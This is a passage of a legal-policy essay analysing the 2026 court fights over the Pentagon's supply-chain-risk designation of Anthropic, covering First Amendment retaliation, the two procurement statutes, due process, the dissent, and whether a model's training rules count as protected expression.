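Katsas wrote that rhetoric like the insults in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. He added that the post, "for all its flourishes", was about the refused term. Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon, and Katsas italicised "to do business". Hegseth had also repeated the demand for "full, unrestricted access" and accused the company of wanting a veto over military operations. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

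This is a fair reading of half the post, and Hegseth plainly was angry about access. But he could have been angry about the publicity too. Katsas had to rule out the publicity as a cause, and quoting the half of the post about the contract does not do that.

Michael's memorandum of 2 March is a bigger problem for the majority than the post, because nobody can dismiss a formal justification as social media bluster. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The First Amendment passage in Reason deals with the post and does not mention that hostility. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority took three reasons from Michael, namely the refusal to allow all lawful uses, Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and an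 Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. The least satisfactory part of the majority's reasoning is that none of these concerns the press.

The episode abroad gave the Department a reason that did not come from the contract negotiations. According to media reports that Anthropic itself put into the record, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about Claude's role in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the exchange "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

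Even if a question put to a contractor is also speech, officials may treat what people say as evidence of what they will do. If a driver wonders aloud whether he will finish a route, a haulage firm does not retaliate against him by giving the job to someone else. This reasoning is much weaker for a newspaper interview about AI policy, which gives little information about whether Claude will keep running during an operation.

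### What the government and its supporters argued

The government's lawyers had made the timeline argument in California before Katsas adopted it. They told Lin that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after the company refused to remove its restrictions. Law&Crime reported that in Washington the government also wanted deference to Hegseth's "considered national-security judgment". The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, calling the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

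By the summer, the government's lawyers in the California case no longer defended Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on the Department's systems. They argued instead that Anthropic's usage policy, its questioning of the Department, the refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the episode abroad had together destroyed the Department's confidence in the company.

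This argument has some merit. A developer that won't give the military the final say in a contract may also not want it to have the final say in training, which is much harder for the Department to inspect. On this view, officials could infer something about the next version of Claude from the refusal. But they could infer the same thing from public criticism. If officials are allowed to exclude a supplier for showing independent moral judgment, they can exclude almost any critic, and Michael did cite the company's public statements as grounds for distrust.

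The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's agenda, filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington. Joel Thayer, its senior fellow for AI policy, had made the case more bluntly in March. His *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) argued that no company should decide how to wage war, least of all a rich one with "a clear ideological agenda". The remark about ideology does not help the government, which needed to show that it objected to Anthropic's terms rather than its beliefs.

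His later version is better. Responding to Lin's August decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. He also accepted that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but argued that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend to sabotage anything.

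Thayer's principle is consistent with the company's right to speak and explains why the Department might want Claude out of its systems. It also suggests that the proper remedy is for the two sides to part ways, which Amodei had several times offered to help with. It gives little support to the President's order to every civilian agency or to Hegseth's order to contractors. Neither order was before the D.C. Circuit, which is one reason the government had an easier case there.

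Some people who thought the Department had behaved badly still described the dispute as one about a contract. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a "fine and reasonable first step" for the Pentagon to insist that the state decides on lawful military use. It said the Pentagon went wrong by retaliating against a company "that refuses the new deal". *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, a March 2026 essay on the constitutional law blog Dorf on Law, questioned whether the government was retaliating for speech at all.

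Anthropic's own lawyers did not clearly separate its speech from its refusal of the contract term. Clearinghouse summarised their March motion as alleging retaliation for the company's refusal to remove Claude's safety limitations. The introduction to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) attributed the designation to the company's "public statements and positions in contract negotiations". A position in a negotiation can be just a refusal, and to win on that alone Anthropic would need a court to treat the refusal itself as expression. A judge who doubted that it was expression could easily read the lawyers' wording as confirming that the dispute was about contract terms.

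### Who has to prove what

The rule on mixed motives comes from *Mt. Healthy* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memorandum on staff dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the teacher first had to prove that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court wanted to protect him from losing his job for speaking, but not to save a job he would have lost anyway.

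In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) the Court restated the rule in terms that somewhat favour the government. Retaliation must be the but-for cause of the harm, so a claim fails when the harm would have happened anyway, even if the official felt some animosity towards the speaker.

The Ninth Circuit added the distinction between "would have" and "could have", which Lin took from its 2008 decision in *CarePartners v. Lashway*. The distinction matters a good deal in government purchasing because agencies have wide discretion over what they buy, so an agency can nearly always show that it could have dropped a supplier. It is harder to show that the same officials would have done so.

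Katsas put the test differently, requiring the company to prove that its speech "caused" the adverse action. He found no causal connection at all, so he did not need to ask whether the government had proved that it would have excluded Anthropic even if it had stayed silent.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case like this one, because nobody knows for certain whether the Department would have excluded a company that refused quietly. Under the two-stage test, once Anthropic proves that its speech was a substantial factor, any remaining doubt counts against the Department, whereas if Anthropic has to prove causation outright, the doubt counts against Anthropic.

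*Mt. Healthy* binds both courts. Katsas's result is consistent with it if there was no evidence that speech played a part, but Michael's complaint about the press makes that hard to maintain. The majority's reasoning would have been stronger if it had accepted that speech was one factor and held that the Department had proved it would have acted anyway. The majority might well have reached the same result that way, but it would have had to explain what the proof was.

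Lin's decision to rule without a trial is also open to attack. In a concurrence in the Ninth Circuit case *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Owens pointed out that the but-for inquiry is "purely a question of fact". If the government appeals Lin's final judgment, the appeals court could therefore send the case back for trial without agreeing with Katsas about motive.

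### The silent refuser and the critic who signs

There are four ways in which an AI developer could have responded to Hegseth's demand. The table shows what the evidence suggests about each.

| | Accepts the "all lawful uses" term | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the press | Hegseth's "many other vendors", who kept working with the Department | No known example |
| Argues in public | Hegseth's offer of 24 February implies no designation | Anthropic, which the Department excluded |

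Of the two hypothetical companies, the one that criticises the Department but signs the contract is easier to assess. By 24 February Anthropic had already published the essay and given The New York Times its interview, yet Hegseth still told its representatives that they could avoid the designation by accepting the term within three days. Michael was still sending contract language on 4 March, after the worst of the public quarrel. It is fairly safe to infer that a developer could have criticised the Department and kept its business if it signed.

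This helps the government less than it seems to, because it shows only that speech alone was not enough to bring on the penalty, not that refusal alone would have been. The timeline argument has the same gap. Katsas's examples from 2024, 2025 and January 2026 all date from when Anthropic was speaking but had not yet given a final refusal, so none of them involves a company that refused without speaking.

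There is only indirect evidence of how the government would have treated a company that refused the term silently. Hegseth's general order of 9 January required the "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so such a company would almost certainly have lost its place on the new platform and probably its existing work. Hegseth's threat on 24 February also points towards exclusion, because he made the designation conditional on refusal and did not mention the press. But officials expressed no distrust while Anthropic was refusing in private, a fact on which Lin relied, and this points the other way. So does Michael's phrase "potentially manageable", which he applied to the business negotiation before describing the steps that he said made Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He did not say at which step the threat became unacceptable.

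The answer probably differs from one measure to another. The Department would have stopped buying from a company that refused the term quietly. It might also have used § 4713, since officials wanted Claude out of their contractors' systems and the statute was a quick way to do that. It is hard to believe that the President would have denounced a company that had stayed quiet, or that Hegseth would have told every military contractor to stop trading with it. On this view, Lin was right about the two directives, and the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is the hardest to decide.

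Hegseth signed the § 3252 and § 4713 designations on the same day, based largely on the same memorandum. In separate cases, Lin found that the first was retaliation and Katsas found that the second was not. The wording of the two statutes cannot explain that difference, because motive depends on what Hegseth and Michael were thinking.

Since Lin treated Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech too, the government had to show how it would have treated a developer that refused without giving anyone its reasons. Yet the evidence of motive she relied on is about Anthropic going public. She stressed how courteous the private talks were, which suggests that officials did not mind hearing Anthropic's reasons in private. Her ruling gives good protection to a company that speaks publicly, but a company that officials punish for what it told them privately would need a different kind of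 evidence.

### What OpenAI's agreement can show

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which makes it the obvious comparison. If the Department gave OpenAI the same two restrictions in binding form, its explanation for excluding Anthropic would be very hard to defend, because officials would have accepted from one supplier the terms they called a national security threat in another. A judge could then reasonably suspect that Anthropic's public criticism explained the different treatment.

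The evidence for that is poor, and some of the evidence against it comes from Anthropic. In his leaked memorandum to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as theatre and called much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about the agreement "just straight up lies". In the blog post *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the contract language OpenAI had shared offered "almost no protections". He also thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not seem to understand how the two companies' red lines differed.

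If Amodei and Mowshowitz are right, OpenAI accepted the Department's term in substance, along with some reassuring language. That would put OpenAI among the suppliers that signed, and the Department treated it well, as the government's account would predict. Anthropic cannot easily argue in court both that OpenAI obtained the same protections and that they were worthless. The episode even helps the government a little, because OpenAI also talked about red lines and the Department still did business with it.

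Anthropic can still draw some support from the comparison. The Department was willing to discuss a safety layer with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, and Michael was willing to keep discussing contract language with Anthropic the following week. Neither fits the view that officials saw all talk of safeguards as a danger to national security.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech, because OpenAI and Anthropic differed in their contracts and their relations with the administration as well as in how openly they had fought the Department. Later revisions to OpenAI's agreement would be even weaker evidence, because they came after the break with Anthropic had become a public controversy.

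Amodei told his staff that the Department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported President Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held to its red lines "with integrity". The Constitution protects a company from punishment for the first two. The third refers to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. A court should not give this list much weight, because Amodei was an angry party guessing at other people's motives. Still, even he did not think that the Department was reacting only to speech.

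### How far courts defer when officials cite security

The government's best precedent in California is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order removing collective bargaining rights from staff at many agencies, on the ground that bargaining interfered with national security. Six unions representing about 800,000 federal workers said that he was punishing them for suing and criticising his administration. They relied on a White House fact sheet in which the administration promised good relations with unions "who work with him" and complained that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda".

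A district judge blocked the order. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in February 2026 and amended its opinion in June. It assumed that the unions could make out a case of retaliation and held that the President would have signed the order anyway. The order contained nothing hostile, though the fact sheet did. The judges read the fact sheet as a whole and found that it was mainly about how union agreements slowed down agencies with security duties. They said the law did not require them to read it "in the worst possible light", especially when the President was owed some deference.

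The court was just as unwilling to infer a motive from the order's coverage. The order let local police officers, guards and firefighters at the listed agencies keep their bargaining rights, except at the Bureau of Prisons, whose staff the lead union represents. The court said there could be various reasons for that distinction.

Judges have good reason to defer on whether a union agreement hampers a security agency, or whether a language model is reliable enough for a battlefield, because they know little about either. They have much less reason to defer on why an official acted, since courts decide questions of motive all the time. In the union decision, the judges conflated the two kinds of question. They wrote that the government had shown that it "would have" issued the order, and not merely that it could have. In support they cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 travel ban case, where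 the Supreme Court asked whether a policy was "inexplicable by anything but animus". Almost any policy with a plausible security purpose passes that test, so using it comes close to letting the government win by showing what it could have done.

If a Ninth Circuit panel reads Michael's memorandum the same way, the government has a real chance of saving the formal designation. Michael wrote mostly about operational control and technical risk but mixed in complaints about the press, much as the White House mixed complaints about hostile unions into its fact sheet.

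Several differences from the union case favour Anthropic, besides the retaliatory language that Lin found in the directives. Every president since 1978 except Joe Biden had used the power in the union case, although never so widely, whereas no American company had ever received a supply chain risk designation. The designation also named only one company, unlike the union order, which covered whole agencies. In the union case, nobody had shown the stated security reason to be false, but in California the government had stopped defending the central factual claim in its own memorandum.

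The sequence of the documents also matters. In the union case, the White House issued a neutral order, a fact sheet and official guidance on the same day. In Anthropic's case, the President and Hegseth announced the punishment in angry posts, and Michael wrote the justification three days later. Courts that give weight to written reasons and little to public remarks will mostly catch careless officials, so a government that wants to punish a critic has reason to prepare sober paperwork before announcing the punishment.

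The D.C. Circuit leaned towards the Department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active conflict. That ruling compared the harm each side would suffer while the case went on, and it did not settle the Department's motive. Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she quoted *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The judges in the union case cited the same decision to support deferring to the President.

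### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its First Amendment argument is that the majority found no retaliatory intent despite the Department's own words. The company quotes Hegseth on its "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology", and notes that Lin found "direct evidence" that speech had motivated the parallel designation.

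The quotations are the weaker half of this argument. Katsas had already considered two of the three and explained why he gave them little weight. The third is ambiguous because Hegseth wrote that "the Terms of Service of Anthropic's defective altruism" would never outweigh soldiers' lives, which attacks both a contract and a belief. Lin's finding is more useful to Anthropic because it rests on Michael's memorandum, which the Department also relied on in Washington. But disagreement with a district judge in another circuit is not one of the usual grounds for a full-court rehearing, so Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with decisions of the Supreme Court and of the D.C. Circuit itself, and that the questions are exceptionally important.

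The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, and Bot Mutiny reported seeing no government response as of 14 October. Little can be inferred from this, because the federal appellate rules allow the winning side to answer a petition for rehearing only if the court asks it to. Even if the full court rehears the case, it may not resolve the speech question. It could decide, as Henderson did, that the statute does not authorise the exclusion, without examining the majority's account of Hegseth's motives.

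## The view that statute and fair procedure decide the matter

A penalised developer can win without proving why officials acted if it shows that Congress never gave them the power they used, or that they used it without a fair hearing. On this view, a developer's main protection comes from procurement law and the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process. Judge Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, and Judge Lin accepted statutory and due process claims alongside the speech claim. These arguments appeal to AI developers because they protect a company that refuses a contract term silently just as well as one that goes to the press.

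### What the two statutes require

Congress enacted what is now § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed military networks to attack through their suppliers. The statute defined a supply chain risk as the possibility that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its operation. In 2012 the Department's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

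Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Congress left out the hearing that contractors normally get before the government bars them from federal work. Lin presumed this was because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights.

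Section 4713, enacted in 2018, gives suppliers more procedural protections than the other law but applies to far more suppliers. The table is based on Lin's and the D.C. Circuit's accounts of the two laws.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
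| Who may use it | The Secretary of War, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for the agency's information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not among the listed steps | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
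| Where to challenge it | District court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

### Why Anthropic did not fit § 3252

Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic met the definition because, by insisting on "unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contract, the company was trying to give itself "an operational veto". But a supplier that tells its customer in advance what it will not allow is doing nearly the opposite of sabotage, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the definition covers covert acts and hacks, not open positions on a contract.

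The government's better argument was that Congress wrote about risk, so the Department did not have to wait for sabotage to happen. It argued that a company that had openly resisted the Department might secretly sabotage a future model if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing to support this prediction except Anthropic's insistence on its terms and a question one executive had asked about an operation and not followed up. By then the government no longer claimed that its assessment was based on anything special about Anthropic's technology. Many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. Lin wrote that the limits Congress put on the power would be meaningless if the Secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

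This is the most secure part of her ruling. It does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and according to Bot Mutiny, even the Washington judges who ruled against Anthropic said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition.

Lin was less convincing about subcontractors. The Department told her that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. She replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern, and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has suspended or debarred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include Claude. It also applies only once the government has at least started to exclude the supplier through another procedure.

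The order to contractors was an easier question. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote, because he plainly lacked the authority. She declined because Hegseth had made the order effective immediately and never withdrawn it, and the Department could enforce it by quietly refusing new contracts to companies that disobeyed. She reasoned that if courts could not review an order because the official had no power to issue it, nobody could challenge officials for exceeding their powers.

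### The steps the Department skipped

The Department's file contained the required sentence about less intrusive measures but no sign that anyone had considered such measures. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none included the discussion that § 3252 requires.

The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but nobody had amended the regulation that assigns the job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Keeping assessment separate from negotiation makes sense because a negotiator can use a threatened designation as leverage and is badly placed to judge whether the danger is real.

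The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information and nobody knows what Congress would have done with a proper briefing.

She also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts strike down agency decisions that lack a genuine, reasoned explanation. Hegseth ordered the designation, Michael produced the factual basis for it one business day later, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency head to begin with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering before it decided.

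This last holding does depend partly on motive. Lin called the security rationale a pretext, based partly on the same evidence she used to find retaliation. An appeals court that disagreed with her about retaliation might also reject the finding of pretext, while leaving in place her holdings on the definition and the missing steps.

### Stigma-plus and the right to be heard

A supplier has no general right to a government contract, and an official insult does not by itself violate due process. But under the courts' "stigma-plus" rule, a person is entitled to fair procedure when the government damages their reputation and also takes away a benefit to which they have a legal right. The classic case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), concerned a law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that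 the public disgrace and the legal ban together entitled a person named in such a notice to due process.

The D.C. Circuit applied the rule to a technology company on 18 August 2026, nine days before Lin's decision. The Department had put Hesai Technology, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". As Lin described the ruling, the label hurt Hesai's reputation, and the listing automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts and financial assistance. These harms entitled Hesai to notice, the government's unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before it was listed, since the government had not shown a specific need for haste.

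Lin saw no principled difference between that listing and Anthropic's designation. The Department had officially labelled an American company an adversary, and the company had lost the right to be considered for federal work on equal terms. Lin gave little weight to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue because they came after her March injunction.

This case shows why notice matters. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. If he had raised this with the company beforehand, it could have explained that it has no such access. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

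The government argued that the chance to ask for reconsideration, or to sue, was enough process. Officials may sometimes act before hearing from those affected, for example when they freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets before the group can move them. Lin found no such urgency here, because the remaining worry was about future versions of Claude, and the Department decides when to install those. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

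### The majority's reading of § 4713

In Washington, Anthropic argued that Congress had written § 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority found that the statute requires neither bad motive nor secrecy. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, sets out the definitions the judges used. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design to deny a function when it trains the model to refuse a task. Judge Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

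The statute's wording gives Katsas some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. His reading also answers the evidence that most damaged the government's case in California, which was that Anthropic had no "kill switch". That hardly matters if the relevant manipulation happens in training, before the Department receives the model. The Department could avoid such manipulation only by never upgrading, and Katsas wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

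Under the majority's definition, a published model specification is close to an admission by the developer that it manipulates its product. The D.C. Circuit drew on Anthropic's own explanations to describe how the company restricts Claude. Anthropic has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a constitution, which Amodei has said gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The government could use OpenAI's Model Spec against OpenAI just as effectively.

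Almost every developer trains its models to refuse something, so the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. The remaining limit is that the government must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The majority was lenient about that too, accepting that Hegseth had wanted "a clean break" rather than the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The statutory phrase "reasonably available" leaves some room for cost and delay, but the Department had an ordinary alternative for its own contracts. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Department had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through normal procurement channels.

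At the argument in May, Katsas suggested that even setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the kill switch, the Department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Other companies' models are opaque too, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave a reason more specific to Anthropic, saying that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a sensible reason to avoid depending on a supplier, but a much odder one for calling the supplier a security risk, since any company can ask for new terms when a contract comes up for renewal.

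### Notice after the fact

Section 4713 required the Department to hear Anthropic before excluding it, but the Department skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security interest. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that this broke the required process. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Department had sent a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority also rejected the due process claim because the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic afterwards.

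Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond before a final decision would have made no difference. The Anthropic panel had more evidence on that question, because Anthropic had responded and Hegseth had rejected the response. But Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and an official who has done that is much less likely to be persuaded than one who is still undecided. Agencies would also have little reason to hold a hearing before deciding if rejecting a response afterwards always cured the failure to hold one.

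The Department also allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of urgency. Officials might reasonably have wanted to stop contractors from building it into new systems straight away, but a few days' notice would hardly have undermined that aim.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation and reached the opposite result. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". From those words and the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

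She also attacked the consequences of what she called a "sterilized definition". Under it, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable is definitely a manipulator, not just a risk. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson found no statutory authority for the exclusion and so did not reach the First Amendment, as Eugene Volokh confirmed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case mistakenly describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is probably missing a "not", because she argues the reverse in the passages quoted from her opinion.

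Frazier (2026) agreed with her in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats. He conceded that legislative history cannot settle a case, but noted that Supreme Court justices of differing views have recently been willing to look beyond a statute's text.

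Henderson probably has the better reading. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, so it most naturally means something similar to sabotage. The majority's reading would cover a software company that disables a feature the customer has not paid for. The change from "an adversary" to "any person" is the strongest point against her, but it only widens who can pose a risk, to include, for example, a malicious insider at a loyal American supplier. It doesn't change what that person has to do.

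Publishing a constitution counts against a developer on Katsas's reading, because it helps to prove the manipulation, but in its favour on Henderson's, because it helps to prove that there was no deception. Henderson's reading would not protect a developer that trained a model to fail at certain military tasks without telling the customer.

### How durable these protections are

A developer that relies on the statutory definitions does not have to separate its speech from its refusal, the problem that divided the courts on the First Amendment. But its protection depends on which statute the government uses. Lin's reading of § 3252 comes from one district judge, and other courts are free to disagree with it. The D.C. Circuit is the only court that hears challenges under § 4713, so its broad reading applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. This gives a Secretary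 who wants to exclude another AI developer good reason to use § 4713.

Congress could also remove the protection § 3252 still gives just by replacing "an adversary" and "subvert" with the broader words it chose in 2018. But changing the statute would not defeat a First Amendment claim.

Procedural victories are even easier for the government to undo. In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit sent the listing back to the Department but left it in force, so the company stayed on the list despite winning its case. Lin set Anthropic's designation aside completely, explaining that she went further because she had found substantive as well as procedural errors. The Department could get a new risk assessment from the right official and send Congress a proper letter within weeks, but it could not use better paperwork to fix the problem that, as she found, Anthropic is not the kind of supplier § 3252 covers.

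These arguments worked least well against the President's order to civilian agencies. Anthropic lost its claim that he had no authority to issue it. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority when they cut Anthropic off. But she based that on the First Amendment and due process violations she had already found, not on any limit in procurement law. A company that had refused in silence would have had only the due process claim against those agencies, and could have counted on no more than notice and a hearing before they stopped using its product.

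## Whether a published policy is itself expression or association

If officials punish a developer for a silent refusal, its First Amendment claim will normally depend on whether the refusal, or the policy behind it, is itself expression. That question could have changed the result in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Katsas found that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term. If holding to a usage policy were protected expression, that finding would have proved causation for Anthropic, and the government would have needed another defence.

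Neither court settled the point. Judge Lin's ruling covers only what Anthropic said about its restrictions.

Whether a restriction is protected as expression or association depends on the form it takes, even when the wording is nearly the same. A developer can publish "no mass surveillance of Americans" on its website, put it in a contract, train a model to follow it, or let the model state it when a user asks for prohibited help.

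| Form of the rule | Closest example in the dispute | First Amendment protection |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence on a website | Amodei's public statement of 26 February | Firm |
| A target in training | The principles on privacy and political freedom that Anthropic uses to train Claude | Contested, with a respectable argument in favour |
| A refusal the model gives a user | The prompts Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Contested, because courts have not settled whether model output is speech |
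| A clause in a contract | The surveillance restriction in the Department's usage policy | Little |

### The sentence on the website

Even the judges who ruled against Anthropic accepted that the Constitution protects its advocacy on the safe use of AI, as the extract in Reason shows. A public rule against mass surveillance is such advocacy, so the government could not order Anthropic to delete the text, or fine the company for posting it, without an extraordinarily good reason.

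The sentence also helps to sell Claude, and courts give advertising less protection than political argument, and misleading advertising none at all. If a developer published the rule and then sold its model for mass surveillance, regulators could probably pursue it for deceiving customers. Michael's memorandum described Anthropic's public statements as "brand-building" and "marketing", but an argument about what governments should do with AI does not become an advertisement just because it is good for business.

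In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic listed "maintaining a Usage Policy" among its forms of public advocacy, along with its essays and its positions on legislation. The published text counts as advocacy, but the policy's binding effect on customers is harder to classify that way, because it would be the same if the document were confidential.

### Training as an editorial choice

The groups that filed a brief with FIRE argued more boldly that shaping a model is a form of expression. As the Cato Institute, one of those groups, summarised it, people at Anthropic chose Claude's training data and gave the model "a set of editorial directions", so its responses resemble a publication with human editors. On this view, a developer that trains a model to refuse help with mass surveillance is acting roughly like a newspaper that declines to print an article. FIRE told Lin that the government cannot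 force a developer to remove its safeguards, just as it cannot dictate a newspaper's contents.

Two appeals court decisions about encryption software give some support to the view that a published policy is expression. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post similar code online. Export rules required both to get a licence. In *Bernstein* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is expression because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. *Junger* is still good law, but the court added that judges should consider what code does as well as what it communicates.

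Both plaintiffs in the encryption cases wanted other people to read their code. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody reads those to find out what the developer thinks about surveillance. The cases therefore give stronger support for protecting Claude's constitution, which was already protected as a text, than for protecting the model that Anthropic trains on it.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is more useful to developers because it concerned the selection of content rather than code. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank their users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds. She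 also rejected the argument that a platform has no First Amendment claim if nobody would mistake the posts for its own views. A model specification looks much like those content standards, because in both cases people write down what their product should not carry and a machine applies those rules on a vast scale.

The comparison with platforms is limited because a platform chooses among things other people have said, whereas a model composes new text on demand and can also search a database or control a machine.

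Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but raised a doubt about AI in a concurrence. If people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the algorithm simply carries out their expressive choice. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", because the model, rather than a human being with First Amendment rights, may then be deciding which opinions to exclude.

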